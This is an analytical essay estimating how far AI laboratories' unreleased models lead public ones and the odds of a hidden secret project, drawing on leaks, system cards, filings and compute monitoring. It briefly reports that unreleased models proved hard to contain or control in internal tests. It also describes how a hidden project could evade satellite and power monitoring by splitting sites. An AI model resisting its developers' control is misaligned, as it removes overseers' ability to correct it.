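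People also added invented claims to the rumour. An anonymous letter that circulated online described an OpenAI system that had broken AES-192, a standard cipher, and mentioned a real NSA research project to make the story more convincing. Nothing since has supported it. The encryption claim was wrong, but anyone who dismissed the whole rumour would have missed the most important change in AI training for several years.

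### The Axios report

Mills published the Axios report on 24 November 2026, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. They also said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

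The article is good evidence that the debate exists, because neither company's published reply denied it. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Because the pause could cost Anthropic revenue, it is stronger evidence of real concern than anything an anonymous employee told a journalist.

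The size of the gap is unclear because Mills gives no benchmark scores, names no unreleased model except the research version of Claude, and does not say how long the companies had had the others. "Far more powerful" could describe a lead of a year. It could also describe the average gap of about 5 points that Brinton read from METR's chart, since 8 points separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. A model that is hard to control is not necessarily far ahead, because control also depends on how the company trained it.

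Axios's more than two dozen sources are probably not independent. They work in a small field, hear the same internal news, and had all just seen the Riemann proof. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The number of sources makes it very unlikely that Axios invented or misunderstood the debate, but it is much weaker evidence that a typical employee would agree.

### System cards, risk reports and a securities filing

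Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover models that only its staff can use. These documents give firmer dates and figures than leaks do, but the company decides what to include.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion about automated research but found the evidence, mainly a survey of 16 staff, inadequate. In an updated review, METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it. A reader could have accepted everything in the February report and still not have expected what METR found in October.

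Anthropic's August report contained several disclosures that were awkward for the company. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the disclosures as a good sign, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

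The existence of a secret model reveals little about the size of its lead. Anthropic does not intend to release Model 2, for example, so the model will never have a release lag. But if it is the model of the same name on METR's chart, it scored less than 2 points above a public model with the same date.

Anthropic's statements about how much AI was speeding up its research changed quickly during 2026.

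| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Mythos Preview | Doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed |
| August | Public risk report | Research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Early November | Securities filing | It "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
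| 10 November | Amended filing | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models |

The August wording set only an upper limit. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated that limit to investors, who could not tell that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Brinsa notes that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". By comparing the August report with the April system card, a careful outsider could still have seen that Anthropic had gone in four months from describing a doubling as remote to saying it had not happened yet.

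The securities filing is more trustworthy in some ways, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. But a company also protects itself from lawsuits by listing every risk it can think of, so it risks little by warning that something "may" happen. The amended version was a firmer commitment.

Anthropic could make this filing without having measured a doubling. Cotra explains that the company's policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic can meet it by either observing or expecting such progress. On 10 November the company said it was relying on expectations and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The filing is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic thought would happen next than of what its best model could already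 do.

### What redactions reveal

A redaction shows that a company has something it prefers to hide. It is more informative when the company does not redact everything by habit. Anthropic apparently doesn't, since it could have vetoed or cut *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but removed nothing. Earlier that year, METR studied AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redactions mattered to its conclusions apart from those it noted.

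The heavy redactions in November therefore suggest that Anthropic considered its research methods and forecasts more sensitive than its evidence about misalignment. The redactions help identify the kind of secret but not the size of the lead. The comparison is also imperfect because Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the internal risk report and had less confidential material to reveal.

Public documents can be edited without leaving a visible gap. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and drafted a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR approved the final wording, which is some protection, but someone who reads only the system card cannot see what changed.

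### Chips, power and data centres

Training a large model takes many chips running for months, and outsiders can often find out roughly how many chips a company has. In early April 2026, before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, used such facts to estimate how much computation went into training it (*My picture of the present in AI*, 2026). An Amazon data centre project called Rainier had about 500,000 Trainium 2 chips in November 2025, which together could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month. If Anthropic used a third of them for three months at 30% of full speed, the training run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

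A commenter made a similar calculation with 300 megawatts of chips running at 40% of full speed and got 1.3 × 10²⁷, about two and a half times as much. Greenblatt's first guess had been 10²⁷. Such estimates can rule out a model trained with a hundred times more compute, but they cannot show how well a company used its chips. If its researchers had found a training method three times as efficient, the buildings and the electricity bill would look the same.

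A company or government that wanted to hide a whole project would have to hide its chips and its power supply. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, a 2024 study by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, lists satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence among the methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Outsiders already use some of these methods. Epoch AI tracks the largest known AI data centres with satellite images and building permits, and estimates their power partly from visible cooling equipment.

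The chance of detection depends heavily on the size of the site. By the commenter's figures, a training run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 240 megawatts for three months, and outsiders would have a good chance of noticing a new site that large. But a project could do the same work in a year with 60 megawatts, or about 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It could also divide the chips among ten 6-megawatt buildings that would look like ordinary data centres from above, although training across several sites is harder.

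Customs records might not reveal the chips either. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The uncertainty in that estimate is several times larger than the number of chips the hidden project would need.

Outsiders would therefore probably notice an undeclared project on the scale of the leading companies' newest sites, but could easily miss one large enough to train a model like Mythos over a year. They would be even less likely to notice a project if a government rented space for it in a known data centre, since satellite images don't show who is using the chips. Finding nothing would then be weak evidence that no project exists, as it was in the early search for Soviet missiles. A small, slow project might fall behind while it was training, so the projects that are easiest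 to hide are less likely to have a large lead.

### Missing papers and new recruits

Flerov could learn something from the missing fission papers because journals were still publishing other physics. AI companies now withhold so much that outsiders can rarely infer a particular subject from what is missing. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 omitted the model's size and details of its training, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some strategically important papers by six months.

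Policies that restrict publishing cover useful discoveries, minor tricks and failed experiments alike. Researchers may also be too busy with products to write papers. Silence would be more informative if one company's researchers stopped publishing on a single topic while its rivals kept publishing on it and the rest of its own staff kept publishing on other topics.

A hire may also have nothing to do with a secret project. AI companies hire mathematicians to write test problems and check answers, so an outsider who saw one join Anthropic could not have been sure that the company was aiming at a famous conjecture. A company that doubles its staff in a year will also recruit more of almost every kind of specialist. An individual hire is therefore about as weak a signal as the algebraic geometer's move to the NSA.

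AI researchers often move straight to a competitor, whereas people who left Bletchley Park stayed silent for decades. Even if they take no documents, the researchers know which approaches worked. Frequent moves between companies should therefore shorten knowledge leads, though outsiders learn nothing about the knowledge itself.

### Outsiders' forecasts and the inside finding

METR's assessment of Anthropic made it possible to check some outsiders' estimates. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to multiply the pace of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's figure for Anthropic in October was about 2, but METR attributed only about 80% of the increase to AI, so the comparable figure is about 1.8.

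In April, Anthropic reported in the Mythos Preview system card that staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that outsiders could not tell what the figure meant. Staff might have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim than that AI helped as much as working four times faster at everything, because people take on extra low-value tasks once AI makes them quick. Greenblatt considered this evidence and guessed that the stronger measure was 1.55 times.

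He also showed how to convert such a figure into overall progress. He assumed that if staff work L times faster with the same computing power for experiments, research on methods goes L^0.55 times faster. He attributed about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to larger training runs, so the overall speed-up is (2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3.

| Speed-up of staff | Where the figure comes from | Overall speed-up by the formula |
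|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess in April | 1.2 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff in April | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | What the formula needs for a doubling | 2.0 |
| 12 | Anthropic's staff in October | 2.9 |

Taking the April survey literally and applying Greenblatt's formula gives 1.8, the same as METR's figure for AI's contribution six months later. That match does not make 1.8 right for April, when AI was less capable. The October poll gives 2.9, well above METR's central estimate, so staff were probably still overstating the gain by this measure.

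Anthropic's conversion was too cautious. In April it had suggested that a doubling would need a gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times what it had observed. By October, staff reported a gain of only 12 times, and METR's central estimate was a doubling. Greenblatt had estimated that a doubling would need a gain of about 5 times, and a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project put it at about 8. The outsiders therefore judged better what a given gain would mean, although Greenblatt's forecast of the gain seems to have been too low.

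Others made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes her January forecast for the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The best model could then do five-hour tasks, and she expected 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for the newest model was about 12 hours. Counted in doublings, more than half of the year's expected progress had happened in under two months. The estimate was very uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

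Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that nobody should have needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace. The September system card supports him, since its figure of at least 1.5 was closer to METR's than Greenblatt's forecast was. But an outsider who believed Anthropic in April would have thought a doubling was far away. The company's statements deserved more weight than many people gave them, particularly as they became more specific, but outsiders still needed to work through the numbers.

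### The case for a smaller speed-up

Sceptics can point out that METR allowed for a figure as low as 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, and got only 1.4 when it included all developers. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

The gains may also be narrower than they sound. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four public measures in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. All three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. The fourth, which allowed models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI traced the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, so faster progress does not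 by itself show that AI was speeding up research.

Records of staff output can mislead too. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. AI often writes longer code than people do for the same purpose, and some of it is code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. An eightfold increase in code could therefore come with a much smaller increase in useful research.

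These objections are good reasons to doubt that the true figure is exactly 2, and they make something like 1.4 entirely possible, but they are less convincing as a defence of 1.15. Most of the METR team settled on about 2 after seeing internal evidence that the sceptics have not seen, and METR had expected a lower figure. Outsiders have to take that evidence on trust, and better public tests may not settle the argument soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that even the abilities of public models are becoming harder to measure.

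## A worked estimate for December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the best internal model at a leading AI laboratory is probably about three months ahead of the best public one. A laboratory could probably keep a decisive training method from its rivals for about ten months. The chance that a completely secret project is ahead of every known laboratory is about 0.5%. Each figure combines measurements with guesses, and the last is nearly all guesswork.

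### Reading months off two curves

Developers release models weeks or months apart, so two developers' models almost never have exactly the same score. Estimating a lead in months therefore requires deciding how to fill the gaps between releases.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, tried three ways of doing this on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Its estimated ECI of 155.5 put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March).

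| Comparison | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Nearest American model above it | 4.4 months |
| Nearest American model below it | 5.3 months |
| Lines fitted to American and Chinese releases | 6.1 months |

American developers passed Kimi K3's score between February and March. Comparing it with the model that scored just above it therefore gives the shortest lag consistent with the release dates, and comparing it with the model just below gives the longest. The formula D − T always gives the shorter figure, because it uses the first closed model at or above the open model's score. Fitted lines use more data and depend less on the timing of individual releases. But they hide real changes in trend, so they would overstate Kimi K3's lag if Moonshot had just started to improve faster.

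Because scores are uncertain, the estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI recalculated its scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. By that lenient rule, open-weight models were four months behind in early 2026. The lag was six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central score.

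The choice of index can matter more than any of this. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On that index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when compared with neighbouring models, and 2.9 months behind when measured with fitted lines.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders had the follower's present score. A calendar lead is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present score, and it can be much longer. scaling01 put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at about 161 and projected that Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the model's announcement. The calendar lead is longer because the best American models had been improving faster than the Chinese ones.

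For internal models, it is easier to check the backward-looking question of how long a laboratory's staff have had a model better than the best one the public can use today.

### How far internal models lead public ones

The recorded release lags suggest a lead of a few months. Anthropic employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and its public counterpart, Fable, came out three and a half months later, on 9 June. However, scaling01 warns that the February version may not have been the one Anthropic later described. The lag for GPT-4 was about seven months. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck counts ten months for OpenAI's o1, but he starts from the first reports of Q*, when OpenAI may have had little more than a promising method. Brinton's reading of METR's chart gives an average of about two months.

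An outsider could reasonably start with a median of a little over two months, and then update on the Riemann proof, the Axios article by Mills, and Anthropic's pause in releases, all from autumn 2026. These three events belong together as one signal, because the employees who spoke to Axios had just seen the proof, and the pause probably came out of the debate they described.

| Length of the lead | Starting probability | Chance of the autumn signals | Updated probability |
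|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| 1 to 3 months | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| 3 to 6 months | 30% | 60% | 41% |
| 6 to 12 months | 5% | 80% | 9% |

The release dates behind this table are measured, but the figures in the second and third columns are judgements. The updated median is three months, with an 80% range of about one to six months.

At Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year on its own index, three months converts to about 7 points, with a range of 2 to 15. Under METR's various assumptions, Anthropic's acceleration is between 1.1 and 2.9 times, which would make three months equal to 4 to 11 points. OpenAI has been improving by about 14 points a year on the public ECI, according to scaling01, so three months would equal less than 4 points on that index. Nobody has published a chart of OpenAI's internal models, so its range should be wider than Anthropic's.

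Buck asked how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job at a frontier AI company, and guessed 2.5 months. The median answer from staff he asked was similar. This agrees well with the estimate above but supports it only weakly, because Buck was also counting what staff know about safety methods and their employers' trustworthiness, and he thought they learned about new capabilities only slightly before everyone else.

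| Change to the assumptions | Median lead |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months |
| Ignore the autumn signals | 2.3 months |
| Count the autumn signals as two independent ones | 3.8 months |
| Start from faster releases (40%, 45%, 13%, 2%) | 2.1 months |
| Start from slower releases, as with GPT-4 (10%, 20%, 40%, 30%) | 5.4 months |

The starting probabilities affect the estimate more than the signals do. An outsider who thinks the companies have returned to their 2022 habits should expect a lead of over five months, whatever Axios reported.

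The pause could soon matter more than either. If no developer released a better model for the next six months, a three-month lead would become a nine-month lead by June 2027. If OpenAI or Google kept releasing models, publicly available models would keep improving even while Anthropic held back. The lead in points could also grow faster than the lead in months if progress keeps accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

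### How long a training method stays secret

Suppose a laboratory finds a method that makes training several times as efficient and keeps it secret. The cryptographic cases suggest that outsiders rediscover such secrets at a rate of about 0.14 a year, or a median of five years. That estimate is much too long for AI, because several rich companies are working on the same problems and hiring one another's staff.

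A laboratory can misjudge its own lead because it may not know which of its unpublished methods its rivals already have. Buck says that people at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them. Buck also says that OpenAI was well ahead in training models to reason at length, and has heard that it wrongly assumed its rivals knew the method too.

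Employees who leave can end a company's lead by taking its secrets to rivals, who then don't need to rediscover them. Buck estimates that an ordinary technical employee knows more than half of what a company's chief executive knows and a well-informed outsider doesn't. He also writes that some researchers have told him, unprompted, what seemed to be important proprietary information.

| Input | Value | Basis |
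|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery rate in cryptography | 0.14 a year | Measured, but from only four cases |
| Extra speed of well-funded AI rivals | 4 times | Judgement |
| People who know the whole method | 40 | Judgement |
| Share of them who join a rival each year | 10% | Judgement |
| Chance that each one gives the rival the method | 15% | Judgement |
| Time for the rival to train a model with it | 3 months | Illustrative figure from Epoch AI |

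Rivals rediscover the method at a rate of 0.14 × 4 = 0.56 a year. Departing staff carry it to a rival at a rate of 40 × 10% × 15% = 0.6 a year. The two rates add up to 1.16 a year, so the median time before some rival knows the method is 0.69/1.16 years, or about seven months. The rival then needs about three months to train a model, for a total of about ten months. The 80% range is 4 to 27 months.

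| Change to the assumptions | Median lead |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| Rivals are no faster than cryptographers were | 14 months |
| Rivals are ten times faster than cryptographers were | 7 months |
| Only 10 people know the method | 15 months |
| 200 people know the method | 5 months |
| 10 people know, and rivals are no faster than cryptographers | 32 months |

The estimate is most sensitive to the assumed number of people who know the method. A company that let only ten researchers see the whole method could keep it secret about three times as long as one that let 200 see it. But a method that only ten people understand is hard to use throughout a large training run.

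The best-documented AI case fits the range. At least 14 months passed between the Q* leak and DeepSeek's description of a comparable method. However, OpenAI gave its rivals a large hint in the tenth month by releasing o1-preview, which showed that the approach worked.

That kind of hint can greatly speed up copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of o1. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one lab moves ahead with a new approach and the others reverse-engineer it. A lab that used a new method only on internal models would give its rivals much less to work from.

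### Open-weight models as a check

Researchers can't directly observe a secret method spreading, but they can measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI has measured this lag several times. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in hacking ability using both short tasks and simulated attacks on company networks.

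| Measured by | Period | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 8 points |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | General (Kimi K3) | 4.4 to 6.1 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photos | About 7 months |
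| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure is at the upper end of AISI's July range. The gap may have started to widen again, since AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. But Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their figures may not be comparable.

Four months is much shorter than the ten-month estimate for a secret method, but the two figures measure different things. The open-weight lag starts when a closed model comes out, by which time its developer has already had it for a while and everyone knows what is possible. Open developers can also train on a released model's answers, which is called distillation, but they can't do this with a model that never leaves the company. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets them reach similar abilities with several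 times less computing power. Buck points out that it can also make the gap in scores smaller than the gap in methods.

A shortage of chips has the opposite effect and lengthens the open-weight lag. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A rival with plenty of chips that learned a secret method could therefore catch up faster than these developers do. Four months is best understood as roughly how long a method's advantage lasts once its results are public, when followers have fewer chips but can copy from the leader.

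Epoch AI thinks its own figure may be too low for two further reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot practise on, and leading companies do not release all their best models. The pause makes the problem of unreleased models worse. If Anthropic and others stop releasing better models in 2027, open developers could reduce the measured lag to zero by matching the last public models, however far ahead the internal ones had moved.

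### A secret project ahead of every known laboratory

A wholly secret project is one that outsiders do not know exists, run by a government or a company with its own chips and staff. An unreleased model at OpenAI does not count, and neither does a government's private copy of Claude.

Such a project would have to meet five conditions to be ahead in December 2026. Each figure in the table is a judgement and assumes that the project has met the conditions above it.

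| Condition | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has tried to build a leading model in complete secrecy | 20% | 20% |
| The project has enough chips | 30% | 6% |
| No outsider has noticed the site or its power supply | 50% | 3% |
| No outsider has noticed the recruitment | 50% | 1.5% |
| Its best model beats every known laboratory's internal models | 20% | 0.3% |

Multiplying only the first and last figures, which leaves out chips, power and staff, gives 4%. Including those three requirements makes the estimate about 13 times smaller.

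Chips are the greatest obstacle. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, about twice Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos, would take about 40,000 H100 chips and 60 megawatts for a year. But Epoch AI notes that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. If a secret project needed three times as much for experiments as for the final run, it would need about 160,000 chips and 240 megawatts. That many chips is within the range of estimates for all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, but one project would have to get most of them. The project could divide the power load among ten ordinary-looking buildings of 24 megawatts each.

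Staff are a smaller obstacle, because wartime Britain showed that people can keep quiet for decades. But the people with the most relevant experience already work for known companies, which pay them very well. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Colleagues would probably notice if dozens of senior researchers left without saying where they were going.

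Even a project with enough chips and people would probably be behind. It could read published papers and train on public models' answers, but this would only help it approach the public frontier, which is about three months behind the best internal models. If it took a year to train its model, the known laboratories would improve by 14 points or more in that time. To finish ahead, it would need much better methods from the start.

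The calculation would be badly wrong if someone had found a method that needed only a tiny fraction of today's computing power. Chips and electricity would then hardly matter, and a small team would be easy to hide. If there is a 1% chance that a secret project has made such a discovery, that adds 20% × 1% = 0.2 percentage points, for a total of 0.5%. This guess contributes almost as much to the total as the other route to a secret lead.

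More generous figures for the five conditions (50%, 50%, 70%, 70% and 30%) would give nearly 4%. Halving all five original figures would give less than 0.01%. The chance that anyone has tried is the least certain, since it depends on the plans of a few governments and there is almost no evidence about those plans.

Some weaker possibilities are much more likely. The table's figures give a 1.2% chance of a large secret project that is not ahead, and smaller projects would be easier to hide. A government could also be secretly ahead in one narrow field, such as finding software flaws, by adding its own data and computing power to a known company's model.

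### What could change the estimates in 2027

| Estimate | Evidence that it was too high | Evidence that it was too low |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models lead by 1 to 6 months | Staff first got a model better than December's best public one after 5 November 2026 | Staff had such a model before 5 June 2026 |
| A method stays secret for 4 to 27 months | Several laboratories turn out to have adopted the same major methods within 4 months of one another | A laboratory reveals a major method that it had used for more than 27 months before any rival |
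| The chance of a secret project in the lead is 0.5% | A thorough count of advanced chips finds very few missing | Investigators find a large data centre with no known user, or a cyberattack beyond any known laboratory's models |

System cards and any further charts from METR could settle the first row within months if they include dates of internal use. Trade secret lawsuits might help with the second row, because courts can make companies disclose when they started using a method. One case outside its range would not refute either estimate, since each range should miss about one time in five.

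The third estimate will be the hardest to correct. If outsiders had an even chance of discovering a large secret project during 2027, a year without a discovery would only cut the 0.3% for such projects to about 0.15%. That year would barely change the 0.2% for a small team with a much better method, because outsiders would have little chance of finding such a team.
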